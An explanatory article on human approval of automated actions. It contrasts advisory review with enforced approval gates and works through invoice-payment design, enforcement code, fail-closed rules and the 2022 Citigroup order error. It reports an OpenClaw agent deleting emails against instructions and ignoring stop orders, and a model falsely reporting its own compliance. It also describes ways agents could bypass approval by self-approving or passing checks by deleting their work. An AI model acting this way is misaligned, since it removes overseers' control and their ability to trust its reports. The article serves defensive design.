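# Human approval of automated actions: enforced precondition or advisory review

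## What it means for a person to approve an automated action

Human approval of an automated action means that a person decides whether a machine may carry out a particular step, such as sending a payment or deleting a file. Organisations use the phrase both for arrangements in which the machine cannot act until the person agrees and for those in which the person gives an opinion but the machine can act regardless.

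Paying supplier invoices shows the difference. Suppose a company gives this job to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to operate other software. The agent can read the company's email, search its purchase records and send money from its bank account. An invoice for €18,400 arrives from a regular supplier. The order is genuine and the amount is right, but a fraudster has changed the supplier's bank account number, and the agent does not notice. What happens next depends on when the company has its finance manager review the payment.

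In one design, the agent pays immediately, and the manager reads a list of the week's payments on Friday. The manager may well spot the strange account number, but the money left three days earlier. In another, the agent messages the manager before it pays, and the manager replies that the account number is wrong, but the agent can still send the money because nothing in the software connects the reply to the payment. In the last design, the agent can only prepare the payment, and the bank releases the money only after the manager approves it.

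### Does the action still happen?

A person provides advisory review when they give an opinion on an automated action that can still happen if they say no or don't respond. Their approval is an enforced precondition if the system checks for it before acting and cannot act without it. The approver is the person whose decision the system waits for.

The effect of a person's silence matters as much as the effect of their refusal. If a bank holds each payment for an hour and then sends it unless the manager objects, a manager who is on a flight has in effect approved it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a required approval a "gate" and a veto window a "switch". They note that a widely used scale of automation places the two side by side, at levels 5 and 6, as if the machine merely had slightly more authority at level 6. In their view, the person's role changes in kind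 between those levels. Without the person, the process produces nothing at level 5 but runs to the end at level 6. A veto is therefore stronger than advice and weaker than a required approval.

| Design | The person says no | The person says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Report after payment | The money has already gone | The money has already gone |
| Consultation before payment | The payment can still go out | The payment can still go out |
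| Time-limited veto | The payment stops, if the answer comes in time | The payment goes out |
| Required approval | The payment does not go out | The payment does not go out |

Delaying approval does not by itself make it advisory. A company could collect its invoices all week and pay them on Friday, after the manager has reviewed the batch. If the company pays no invoice without the manager's signature, approval is still an enforced precondition.

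The answer can, however, differ between actions within the same system. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route. Similarly, an invoice agent might need approval for every payment but be free to edit the account numbers in the company's supplier records. The manager might then check payments against records that the agent had already altered.

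Who decides that a person should be asked also matters. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software built around AI agents, describes three ways to trigger a review. A developer can specify that certain actions need review, and the surrounding software then enforces the checkpoint. An agent can request human input when it is uncertain. The program that coordinates the agents can also call for a manual review when it detects a warning sign, such as unusual behaviour or mounting costs. Only the developer's checkpoint could be relied on to put the forged invoice in front of a person, because nothing about the invoice made the agent uncertain, and a payment of the right amount to a regular supplier may not look unusual.

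### Why "human in the loop" does not settle the matter

All of these designs are called "human in the loop". In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the phrase to several separate traditions. In aviation, the human in the loop prevents unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, people supply the labels and feedback a model learns from, a role that need not involve stopping any action.

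Definitions of the term vary accordingly. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) defines it as active involvement in which people give real-time feedback to guide or correct a system's outputs. The manager whose emailed objection has no effect on the payment could fit that description. Baum and Laux would restrict the term to cases where no output can occur without the person's contribution, which is close to an enforced precondition. Their definition would remove the ambiguity if everyone adopted it, but a reader who finds the term in a contract or product description cannot assume it has that meaning.

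The broader term "human oversight" has the same problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists approval checkpoints, live monitoring and batch review under that heading. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), the overseers are tutors who read transcripts of students' conversations with an AI system and comment on its answers. Their work is much closer to the Friday report than to a bank that waits for a signature.

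*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, argues that a human in the loop is "not a binary safeguard". A person can be in the loop by choosing the agent's goal, approving a single payment or investigating an incident afterwards, and each role gives them different information. If the agent asks for approval after it has already done something irreversible, the review calls the exchange "notification rather than control".

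### Stopping an action and judging it

An enforced precondition guarantees that a person can stop an action, but not that they will think about it. A finance manager who clicks "approve" on every payment without opening the invoices can block any payment, but would still let a forged invoice through. A careful auditor who reads the Friday report may recognise the forgery immediately but be unable to prevent the payment. A company can therefore give someone the power to stop an action without ensuring that they judge it, or have someone judge it who cannot stop it.

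Research on oversight makes a similar distinction. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that a person must meet to reduce risk reliably. The first is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and what would avert it. The other two are self-control, which includes being able to stay focused on the task, and fitting intentions. Causal power concerns whether the person can stop the action, and the other conditions mainly concern whether they can judge it well.

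Sterz and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a broken stop button or a setting in which nobody takes the person's actions into account. The consulted finance manager has this kind of option. The harm goes beyond the lost payment, since the manager's name is on the correspondence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

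Good judgement depends partly on what the approver sees. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in its details, while someone who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. If the agent asks for permission to "pay this week's suppliers", the manager never sees the altered account number. If it asks about every database lookup, the number may appear on the two-hundredth request. Attention also tends to fall as similar requests repeat, an effect known as habituation.

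It also matters whether the approver's judgement is independent of the machine. Baum and Laux observe that two people can hold the same causal position while one forms a judgement separately from the machine and the other through it. A manager who telephones the supplier to confirm the account number checks the agent independently. A manager who reads only the agent's summary of the invoice provides a much less independent check, because the summary will repeat whatever the agent got wrong.

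Baum and Laux go further, arguing that a person who approves everything without real judgement provides no oversight, even if the process cannot run without them. They add that someone who monitors well from outside and can actually intervene may protect people better than a perfunctory approver. This is a good reason not to treat approvals alone as proof of oversight, but the gate still has value. In the invoice example, an inattentive approver could start paying attention and block a bad payment, which a manager who is only consulted has no power to do.

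### The approver's two errors

An approver can make two kinds of error. A wrongful approval allows an action that should have been refused, such as the payment to the fraudster. A wrongful refusal blocks an action that should have been approved, such as a payment owed to an honest supplier. The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that an approver refuses.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the detection rate when harmful requests are rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 invoices are fraudulent. A manager who checks them all refuses eight of the fraudulent invoices and 20 of the 990 sound ones. The manager's detection rate is 80%, and 978 of the decisions are correct. A colleague who approves every invoice unread makes 990 correct decisions but has a detection rate of zero.

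The detection rate is not enough by itself either, because an approver can reach 100% by refusing everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, therefore treats checking as a problem in signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for telling a signal from noise. Applied to approvals, the theory takes the detection rate, H, and the share of sound requests that the approver refuses, F, and derives two quantities:

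d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. The first quantity, d′, measures how well the approver tells harmful requests from sound ones. The second, c, measures how much evidence the approver wants before refusing, and a positive value means a leaning towards approval. The manager who caught eight frauds has a d′ of about 2.9 and a c of about 0.6. A warier manager with the same d′ could detect 95% of frauds, but would also refuse about 11% of the sound invoices, or some 105 a month. Greater suspicion therefore reduces missed frauds but increases wrongful refusals. Both fall only if the manager gets better at telling the invoices apart, for instance through access to the supplier's confirmed account details.

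How much evidence an approver should need before refusing a request depends on how rare harmful requests are and how much harm each kind of error does. In the example, sound invoices outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1. If a wrongful approval does 50 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, and correct decisions do none, the manager should refuse whenever a fraudulent invoice is at least about twice (99 divided by 50) as likely as a sound one to produce the evidence. If the two errors do equal harm, a fraudulent invoice would have to be at least 99 times as likely to produce it.

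*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also counts blocking an action that breaks no written rule as a false alarm. According to the paper, it is better to raise the matter with the person whose decision it is. By this standard, a finance manager who thinks an order is extravagant should talk to the department that placed it rather than block the supplier's invoice.

A company seldom knows what share of frauds its approver catches, because a fraud that the approver lets through may never be discovered. Wrongful refusals are easier to count, since unpaid suppliers complain within weeks.

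### Origins in bookkeeping and nuclear weapons

Required approval is much older than AI. In bookkeeping, it is based on separation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no one person controls all of it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, sets the current rules for federal agencies in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). GAO has managers consider separating authority, custody and accounting. For an invoice, one person authorises the payment, a second controls the bank account and a third keeps the books. A clerk who held all three jobs could invent a supplier, pay it and hide the entry. GAO concedes that separation cannot fully prevent abuse, because employees can collude.

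The same standards distinguish preventive controls, which act before an unwanted event, from detective controls, which find it afterwards so that someone can correct it. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first because they are generally the most cost-efficient. The Friday report is a detective control, and its value depends on how quickly the company acts on it. A bank may be able to recall a payment after an hour but is much less likely to succeed after a month.

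Banks built separation of duties into their software as maker-checker, a procedure in which one person enters a transaction and another must approve it. When an invoice agent's payments need a manager's approval, the agent is the maker and the manager is the checker. Some high-value systems require several checkers.

The two-person rule for nuclear weapons is a stricter version, under which no one may work on or fire a weapon alone. Reiter's *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* dates the American rule to the late 1950s, when the government began to require two people to act simultaneously to fire any nuclear weapon. This was meant to reduce the risk that a single deranged officer or an unauthorised civilian could set one off. The rule is also built into American missile silos, where, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, two keys are placed too far apart for one person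 to turn both in the short time allowed. The rule binds the people who carry out a launch order but not the president who gives it. Presidential advisers can object but cannot block the order, so their role is advisory review.

The US Air Force's *DAFI91-101* (2020) covers judgement as well as locks. It requires each member of a two-person team to know the safety requirements of the task, be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure", and take immediate steps to stop a wrong procedure when they see one. Two people who hold only interim certification may not form a team. A second person who is merely present does not satisfy the rule, and few companies set a comparable standard for managers who approve invoices.

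### Why AI agents have made the question larger

An agent that acts through tools can do damage before anyone reads its output, whereas a user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer. Mitchell and colleagues list agents that silently edit or delete files, leak sensitive information and make unauthorised financial transactions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* cites an August 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic on models that took unauthorised actions on the live internet during security tests. Some of the test environments had been connected to it by mistake.

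Developers build agents to work out their own steps, as Mitchell and colleagues note, so nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take and test them all in advance. Much of the checking therefore has to happen while the agent is running, and it often falls to the user, who started using the agent to save time and now has to supervise it.

Developers have responded by making approval adjustable. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that pause for confirmation before consequential actions, agents that act first and then show their results, and agents that run alone until a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation, triggers a request. Anthropic's Claude Code offers modes that range from full autonomy to mandatory approval of every tool call. Approval can therefore be an enforced precondition for an agent on one computer and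 absent for the same agent on another, so people can't tell which applies from the agent's name alone.

The Singapore Consensus states that people cannot approve every action as chains of actions grow longer. It recommends fixed points at which people make decisions, with fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable. Ordinary instructions are not precise enough for this. "Pay our suppliers", for example, does not set a spending limit or specify who must approve a new account number. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that developers should translate such instructions into permissions that a machine can enforce, with named resources, limits on value and time, and explicit approval requirements.

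## How software makes an action wait for approval

The simplest way to make an agent wait for approval is to include an instruction such as "ask me before you delete anything" with the task. The agent will usually comply, but the instruction is only text that its language model reads. If the model overlooks or loses it, nothing else stops the action. This happened in February 2026 to a researcher who works on keeping AI systems under control.

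### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using an open-source agent called OpenClaw to sort old email. The agent ran on a Mac mini, and she could message it from her phone. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent had worked for weeks on a small "toy" inbox. Yue then gave it access to her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

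The agent began deleting emails. Willison (2026), who reproduced Yue's posts on his blog, describes a screenshot in which the agent lists the commands it is running. In one comment, the agent describes a "nuclear option" that would bin everything older than 15 February unless it was on a list of emails to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes she told the agent three times to stop, the last time in capitals, but it kept running commands. She ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there.

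Yue blamed compaction, in which software replaces older material with a shorter version when the model's space for text fills up. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent's chat shares that space with every email it opens. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares compaction to saving a picture as a JPEG, which discards some detail. The agent had worked for weeks on a small inbox, but that was little evidence of how it would handle a large one. By Yue's account, her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and her instruction was lost in the process.

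That is her reconstruction, and she was not certain of it. She had earlier deleted the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed some. Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central reports hundreds of deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who spoke of the entire inbox.

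Afterwards the agent produced an apology and saved a new rule in its memory file: "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute". That file survives compaction, so the rule should last longer than a chat message, but the model still has to read and follow it. As Jarmak writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a remembered instruction "has no independent causal path to enforcement". Yue's orders to stop also depended on the model following them. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". Each of her messages, however, contained other words.

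OpenClaw already offered a stronger control, a setting that holds every command until the user allows it. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026) describes this setting in a version dated two days before Yue's post. The program running on the computer applies it regardless of what the model remembers. Since the agent was deleting email by running commands, the setting should have caught the first deletion. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", but neither Windows Central nor Tom's Hardware reports how she had configured the setting.

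*IACDM* (Moreira, 2026) describes a method for building software with AI in which a separate program decides when the work may move to its next phase. The agent can request the move but cannot grant it. When one version of the tool lost the ability to enforce this, the model began reporting its own compliance, and the version was withdrawn. Moreira presents this as a single uncontrolled observation, so it doesn't show how often models do this.

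### The life of one payment

Suppose the company with the forged €18,400 invoice rebuilds its agent so that payments wait for the finance manager's approval. The agent loses its access to the bank and can only propose payments. Each proposal goes to the enforcement point, a component that every covered action must pass through and that can refuse any of them.

The enforcement point saves an exact copy of the account number, amount, currency and invoice number. It marks the request as pending, sets a deadline and notifies the manager. The agent receives a reference number and can move on to the next invoice. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers, describes a hold of this kind that can last for months without keeping the agent running.

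The manager signs in, reads the request and decides. The decision includes a fingerprint of the payment, a short code computed from its details. Changing even one digit of the account number produces a different code. The enforcement point checks the fingerprint when it records the decision and again just before it pays.

```
"stop" means: save r, unlock it and send nothing.

propose(payment):                     # the agent may call this
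    if a rule forbids payment: return "refused"
    r = new request
    r.payment  = copy of account, amount, currency, invoice number
    r.deadline = now + 48 hours
    r.state    = pending
    save r; notify the approver
    return r.id

decide(id, answer, seen):             # only a signed-in approver may call this
    load and lock r
    if r.state is pending and now > r.deadline: r.state = expired
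    if r.state is not pending: stop
    if seen ≠ fingerprint(r.payment): stop
    if answer is "approve":
        r.approved = seen
        r.state    = approved
    else:
        r.state    = refused
    save and unlock r

execute(id):                          # only this code holds the payment key
    load and lock r
    if r.state is approved and now > r.deadline: r.state = expired
    if r.state is not approved: stop
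    if fingerprint(r.payment) ≠ r.approved: stop
    if a rule now forbids r.payment: stop
    r.state = executed
    save and unlock r
    bank.pay(r.payment, key = id)
```

A pending request can become approved, refused or expired. An approved request can become executed or expired. Refused, expired and executed requests cannot change state, so a second attempt needs a new request and a new decision.

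The final step takes the payment details from the saved copy, so the agent cannot substitute different ones. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes the same approach for commands sent to another machine. The software stores a plan when it asks for approval and later runs that plan. If the caller has changed the command in the meantime, the software rejects it as a mismatch.

Making an approved payment exactly once is difficult. The program marks the request "executed" just before sending the instruction to the bank, so two copies of the program cannot both use the same approval. But the computer might crash before the bank receives the instruction, or after the bank has paid and before the receipt arrives. When the program restarts, it cannot tell which happened. Jarmak recommends recording the intended operation and an identifier for it beforehand, then retrying with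 the same identifier. A bank that recognises the identifier returns the original result instead of paying again. If the bank cannot do this, someone has to check the account before the company resends anything.

### Closing every other route

The sequence protects the company only if there is no other way to pay. This requirement comes from military computing. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though some might write hostile programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a user or program to reach data, another program or a device against a list of what that user may do.

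Anderson required the checking mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. He used these requirements to explain why a Honeywell computer of the time was insecure. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the check did not always apply, because most of the operating system ran with it suspended, even when working on a user's behalf. Treating the whole operating system as part of the checking mechanism would not have helped, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test completely.

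The invoice system could fail in the same way. Suppose the company adds approval to its new payment function but still lets staff pay suppliers by uploading a spreadsheet to the bank. An agent that can write files and use a browser could upload one too, without approval. Jarmak found a similar gap in an approval queue built to reserve certain decisions for people, which scripts could bypass when components were missing. The software also built commands without validating them, which made it less certain that the computer ran what the reviewer had read.

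An agent that can control the mouse may also be able to click "approve" itself. OpenClaw's Mac app refuses its own mouse and keyboard control while an approval is waiting. According to the current version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, this block does not cover browser automation or other companies' automation software on the same machine. OpenClaw advises users not to combine approval prompts with unrestricted computer control for a model they do not trust.

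An approval check can also fail when the agent supplies the evidence for it. If the enforcement point looks for a field reading "approved by finance manager", and the agent fills in that field, the agent can approve its own payment. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj call this self-attestation in *Bounded Loops* (2026), and found three cases of it in their own software. Their remedy is to check a value that the party being judged cannot control. In the invoice system, that value is the decision recorded when the manager signed in.

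### Keeping the payment key away from the agent

An agent that holds the bank's payment key can bypass the enforcement point. Telling it not to use the key does not change this because, as Jarmak notes, a warning in a prompt removes none of an agent's capabilities. The company should therefore ask the bank for two credentials, one that lets the agent read invoices and prepare payments and another that lets the enforcement point release them. Some high-value systems go further and make a transaction cryptographically invalid without the approvers' signatures.

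The release credential should also have its own limits. If it works only for supplier payments below €50,000, a wrongful approval cannot empty the account. Jarmak recommends restricting the identity that carries out an action so that a mistaken approval cannot authorise anything beyond the operation under review.

One of Jarmak's own systems lets agents read company data but gives them no way to change it. Each request runs under the identity of the person who made it, so the agent cannot have more authority than that person. However, some requests may fail because the person lacks a permission that a shared account used to provide, and the company may be tempted to bring back that powerful account. Jarmak suggests first working out which authority the action needs, then counting the failures and requests for wider access.

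### Binding, expiry and single use

Binding ties an approval to one exact action, so any change to the action voids the approval. Suppose the manager approves "pay supplier 214" and the system looks up the account number only when it pays. Anyone who edits the supplier's record between approval and payment can redirect the money, and the approval will still appear valid. The approval therefore has to cover the account number. Binding doesn't help if the number was already wrong when the manager approved it, as in the forged invoice.

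Binding is harder for agents that run commands, because a command often refers to a file whose contents can change after approval. For example, someone could edit pay.sh after a user approves "run pay.sh". OpenClaw binds approved commands on connected machines to the exact arguments, the working folder and, where applicable, the location of the program. It also tries to bind the script file, and refuses to run the script if the file changes after approval. If it cannot identify exactly one file to bind, it does not create the approval. OpenClaw describes this file binding as "best-effort", since a program can load other files in ways that OpenClaw does not track.

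An approval should expire because circumstances change. In the days after a payment request, the supplier may report a fraud, or a colleague may pay the invoice by hand. In OpenClaw's chat approvals for connected machines, cancelling the agent's turn also cancels any approval it was waiting for, and answering later does not restore it. The Mac app checks a command against the current rules immediately before running it, so an earlier approval does not override rules that someone has tightened since the request.

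An approval that isn't limited to one use becomes a standing permission. An agent that mistakes a slow response for a failure could then make the same €18,400 payment twice. Standing permissions can be useful for harmless, repetitive commands, and OpenClaw offers an "always allow" button for them. The permission normally covers the same command in the same folder. Permissions saved before version 2026.8.1 did not include the folder, so OpenClaw deactivates them after an upgrade.

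The same "Allow Always" button can grant much more for some external tools, where it covers one named tool with any arguments. If that tool made payments, one click could authorise any amount to any account.

### When nobody answers or something breaks

A system fails closed if it refuses the action when the check is broken, absent or unanswered. OpenClaw does this by default when it needs an approval but cannot reach an approval screen, or when the request times out. It also refuses commands on the Mac app when the database holding its rules is unavailable. But users can change what happens after a timeout, and the most permissive setting can let the action run even though nobody answered.

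In unattended runs that start in manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged another way to approve it. When a server-side safety model reviews actions in place of a person, Claude Code also denies any action for which the model returns no decision.

A check that fails open can look sound until something it depends on is missing. Jarmak built one to stop a coding agent from changing code until the agent had reproduced the fault it was meant to fix. The check depended on another program, and on a machine without that program it enforced nothing, although it was still installed. Jarmak describes a single case and does not estimate how common such failures are.

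Bhardwaj and colleagues searched a catalogue of automated checks on agents' work for a related fault and found 47 checks that had it, in code that had already passed review and shipped. These checks passed when the thing they were supposed to examine was absent, so an agent could pass by deleting its own work. One check, meant to catch invented legal citations, searched only for citations that resembled those on its reference list, so it did not examine an invented case from an unknown series of law reports. A payment check that looks for "no mismatch with the supplier's record" could similarly pass a payment to a supplier that has no record.

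Cloudflare gives developers a short example program that waits up to seven days for someone to approve an expense, then processes it without checking that an approval arrived. A separate example on timeouts includes that check and stops if there was no approval. If an expired wait returns an empty answer, as the second example implies, the first program would pay the expense without approval. A developer who copies it would need to add the check to prevent this.

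When a system fails closed, a broken approval service stops honest suppliers' payments as well as fraudulent ones. Recording "expired" separately from "refused" helps prevent people from mistaking a missed notification for a judgement about the invoice. Cloudflare's guide also shows how to send a reminder after four hours and refer the request to a more senior manager after 24 hours, while the payment stays on hold.

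### Emergency overrides

Waiting for approval is sometimes riskier than acting without it. For example, the electricity supplier may be about to cut off the factory while the finance manager, who must approve the payment, is on a flight. If the company has no official procedure for this, staff will be tempted to share the manager's password or keep a spare payment key. Either would mean that the enforcement point no longer controls payments.

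An emergency override should therefore be part of the enforcement point. In the invoice system, a named director could release one payment after entering a reason. The system would record the payment, the director and the time, and notify someone outside the finance team, who would review the payment the next morning. The agent should have no access to the override, because it could use it to bypass approval.

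OpenClaw has a "break-glass" command that skips approvals, but only if the computer's own approval settings also permit commands to run without prompts. If those settings require a prompt every time, the user still sees one. The machine's owner can therefore decide in advance whether an override is available. This limit does not provide a record or a review of overrides, so an organisation would have to add both.

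The review depends on a trustworthy record. Cloudflare's sample code for an "immutable" log stores each decision, who made it, when and why, but it uses an ordinary database table, and nothing in the code prevents the same program from changing an entry later. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a chained log in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so changing an entry later breaks the chain. A company could get similar protection by sending each entry to a system that the finance team cannot edit.

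### Allow, ask and deny rules in current products

Products for running agents usually let the user sort actions into those the software runs immediately, those it asks a person about and those it refuses. The software enforces these rules outside the model, so they still apply if the agent forgets its instructions. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* lists five settings for commands, which treat familiar and unfamiliar commands differently.

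| Setting | Command on the approved list | Command not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Refused | Refused |
| Allowlist | Runs | Refused |
| Ask | Runs | Waits for a person |
| Auto | Runs | An automated reviewer decides or asks a person |
| Full | Runs | Runs |

Under "ask", commands on the approved list can run without a person seeing them. If a user puts an email program on the list without restricting its arguments, the agent can use it both to search an inbox and to empty it. OpenClaw users can restrict an entry to particular arguments, or use a separate option to turn on prompts for every command. Outside OpenClaw's isolated test environment, the default is "full", which has no routine prompts, so the enforcement point requires no approval until a new user changes the setting.

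In Anthropic's Claude Code, a deny rule blocks an action in every mode, including the mode that skips most permission prompts. An ask rule still prompts the user in auto mode, where a second model otherwise reviews actions instead. A company that wants a person to approve each payment should write an explicit ask rule, because auto mode alone may never show the payment to anyone.

The order in which software checks its rules also affects whether it asks for approval. Docker's *Permissions* gives the order as deny, allow, ask. A rule that allows every banking tool would therefore take effect before a narrower rule that requires a prompt for payments. The narrower rule would still appear in the settings, but nobody would be asked to approve a payment.

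### Testing whether a refusal stops the payment

Jarmak divides checks into two kinds. A mechanical check blocks an action until some condition is met, such as a valid signature. An attentional check shows a person evidence and requires them to decide. The invoice system uses both.

An attentional check fails if the approver clicks without reading, but a mechanical check also fails if it enforces the wrong condition. In Jarmak's systems, for example, commands that change something only simulate the change unless the caller adds the word "apply". This prevents accidents, but an agent that can add the word itself can make the change without anyone's approval. Another of Jarmak's systems gave a piece of work a quality score of 950 out of 1,000, where 850 was required. Jarmak did not record how many defects got past the check or how much reviewer time the system saved, so the score does not establish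 that the check worked.

Jarmak therefore recommends testing a check by trying to make it fail. The tester works in an isolated copy of the system, so that a failure cannot cause real damage, and follows one action from proposal to final result. The tester then removes or breaks each component that the check depends on, one at a time, and tries every possible decision as well as every other route to the same action. For the invoice system, this would mean connecting the enforcement point to a test bank account and running trials such as these:

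| Trial | Correct result in the test account |
|---|---|
| Refuse the payment, then try every other payment route | No payment |
| Approve it, then change one digit of the saved account number | No payment |
| Approve it, then let the deadline pass | No payment |
| Leave the request unanswered | No payment |
| Shut down the database that stores approvals | No payment |
| Remove a program that the check needs | No payment |
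| Approve it, then run the payment step twice | One payment |
| Crash the system after the bank has paid, then restart it | One payment |

The tester should check the bank account because, in an advisory system, the approval log may correctly record that the manager refused even though the payment went out. Jarmak also recommends asking approvers which risk they think they are checking, then comparing their answers with what the system does. For example, a manager may believe that the software has already verified the account number, while its developers assumed that the manager would do it.

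A software update alone can justify repeating the trials. Since version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor have started in auto mode on every plan unless a setting specifies otherwise. Before that, according to Anthropic, auto mode was the default only on some plans. On the others, if a user had never chosen a mode, installing the update could result in a model reviewing actions that had previously waited for a person.

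## Warnings that can be overridden and blocks that cannot

Software often checks a request before a second person sees it. For example, if a clerk enters a payment to a supplier whose account number has changed, the payment system might display a soft block, which is a warning that the person making the request can override. A hard block would reject the payment without giving the clerk a way to override it.

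A soft block leaves the decision with the person who may have just made the mistake. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm entered an order more than 7,000 times too large and overrode hundreds of soft blocks. Hard blocks stopped over half of the order by value, but the firm still sold $1.4 billion of shares. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined it a total of £61.6 million for weak trading controls. Each regulator's *Final Notice* (2024) follows the order through all of the firm's checks.

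### How $58 million became $444 billion

A client had asked to sell futures on a world share index. To offset part of the firm's resulting risk, the trader planned to sell $58 million of European shares. A tool that could have worked out which shares to sell was unavailable that morning, so the trader entered the order directly into the desk's order system, PTE.

PTE accepted either a value in dollars or a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so PTE created a basket of 349 orders, one for each stock, with a total value of $444 billion.

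The trader checked the size in a field that normally multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down, so PTE used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them. An empty field would have been safer because it would have given the trader a reason to check the others.

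### What each check stopped

At 08:56, PTE opened a window containing 711 warnings, 65 from hard blocks and the rest from soft blocks. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The window had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and PTE did not require the trader to read the list before choosing one. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling.

The hard blocks still cancelled any order for a single stock that exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares, which removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. There were more hard-block warnings than cancelled orders, presumably because some orders exceeded both limits.

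PTE then opened a second window, headed "Final Trade Confirmation". It gave the total value of the 291 remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK". Because this window showed the correct total, the long list in the first window cannot explain the mistake. The confirmation was also a soft block, so the same trader could override it.

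The orders went to CitiSmart, a trading system that divides large orders into small pieces and sells them over the day. CitiSmart rejected seven orders because of missing data or closed markets. It began selling the rest, and four automatic controls suspended most of them as trading continued.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket entered in PTE | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by PTE's hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
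| Sent to CitiSmart after the final confirmation | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected by CitiSmart on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted for trading | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | 283, in part | $1.4 billion |

The FCA also says that controls kept $255 billion from trading, which includes the $248 billion that the hard blocks cancelled and the $7 billion that CitiSmart rejected.

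One of CitiSmart's controls suspended sales of a stock if its price had moved by 15% since the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% in March 2020 because the pandemic was making prices more volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the error. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA concluded that it would have suspended more at the old threshold.

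### The teams that were watching

CitiSmart also produced 284 alerts, one for each incoming order above $25 million. These alerts did not hold the orders, so they could help only if someone read them and acted.

The team that normally watched for them was on scheduled leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48, eight minutes before the order went out. The covering desk usually monitored orders from outside clients. As European share prices fell, its staff answered clients' questions, called other trading desks and searched the newswires for a cause. The alerts on their own monitoring system identified the desk and the trader responsible, but the staff did not escalate them.

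A second team used a different system, which filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts that CitiSmart sent. This team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the order had ended, and followed up four hours later when it got no reply.

The trader found the mistake at 09:07 while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The firm's records should have shown a $1.075 billion position that would gain from rising prices, but they showed a growing $800 million position in the opposite direction. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering it. The firm lost $48 million, and an index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

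Both monitoring teams provided advisory review, because the sales continued whether or not they responded. Better staffing might have shortened the delay, but some shares would still have been sold before anyone could read an alert.

### Why the hard blocks let $196 billion through

London's PTE had no hard block on the total value of a basket. It had a soft block at $100 million, which the order triggered, but the warning contained no amount because the price feed was down. It read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("wave notional" was the firm's term for a basket's total value). The message was at the bottom of the list of 711.

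Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on total value since May 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. According to the FCA, the same block in London would have cancelled the entire basket. The firm added one there 11 days after the error. Such a block also needs to fail closed, stopping any basket whose total the software cannot calculate.

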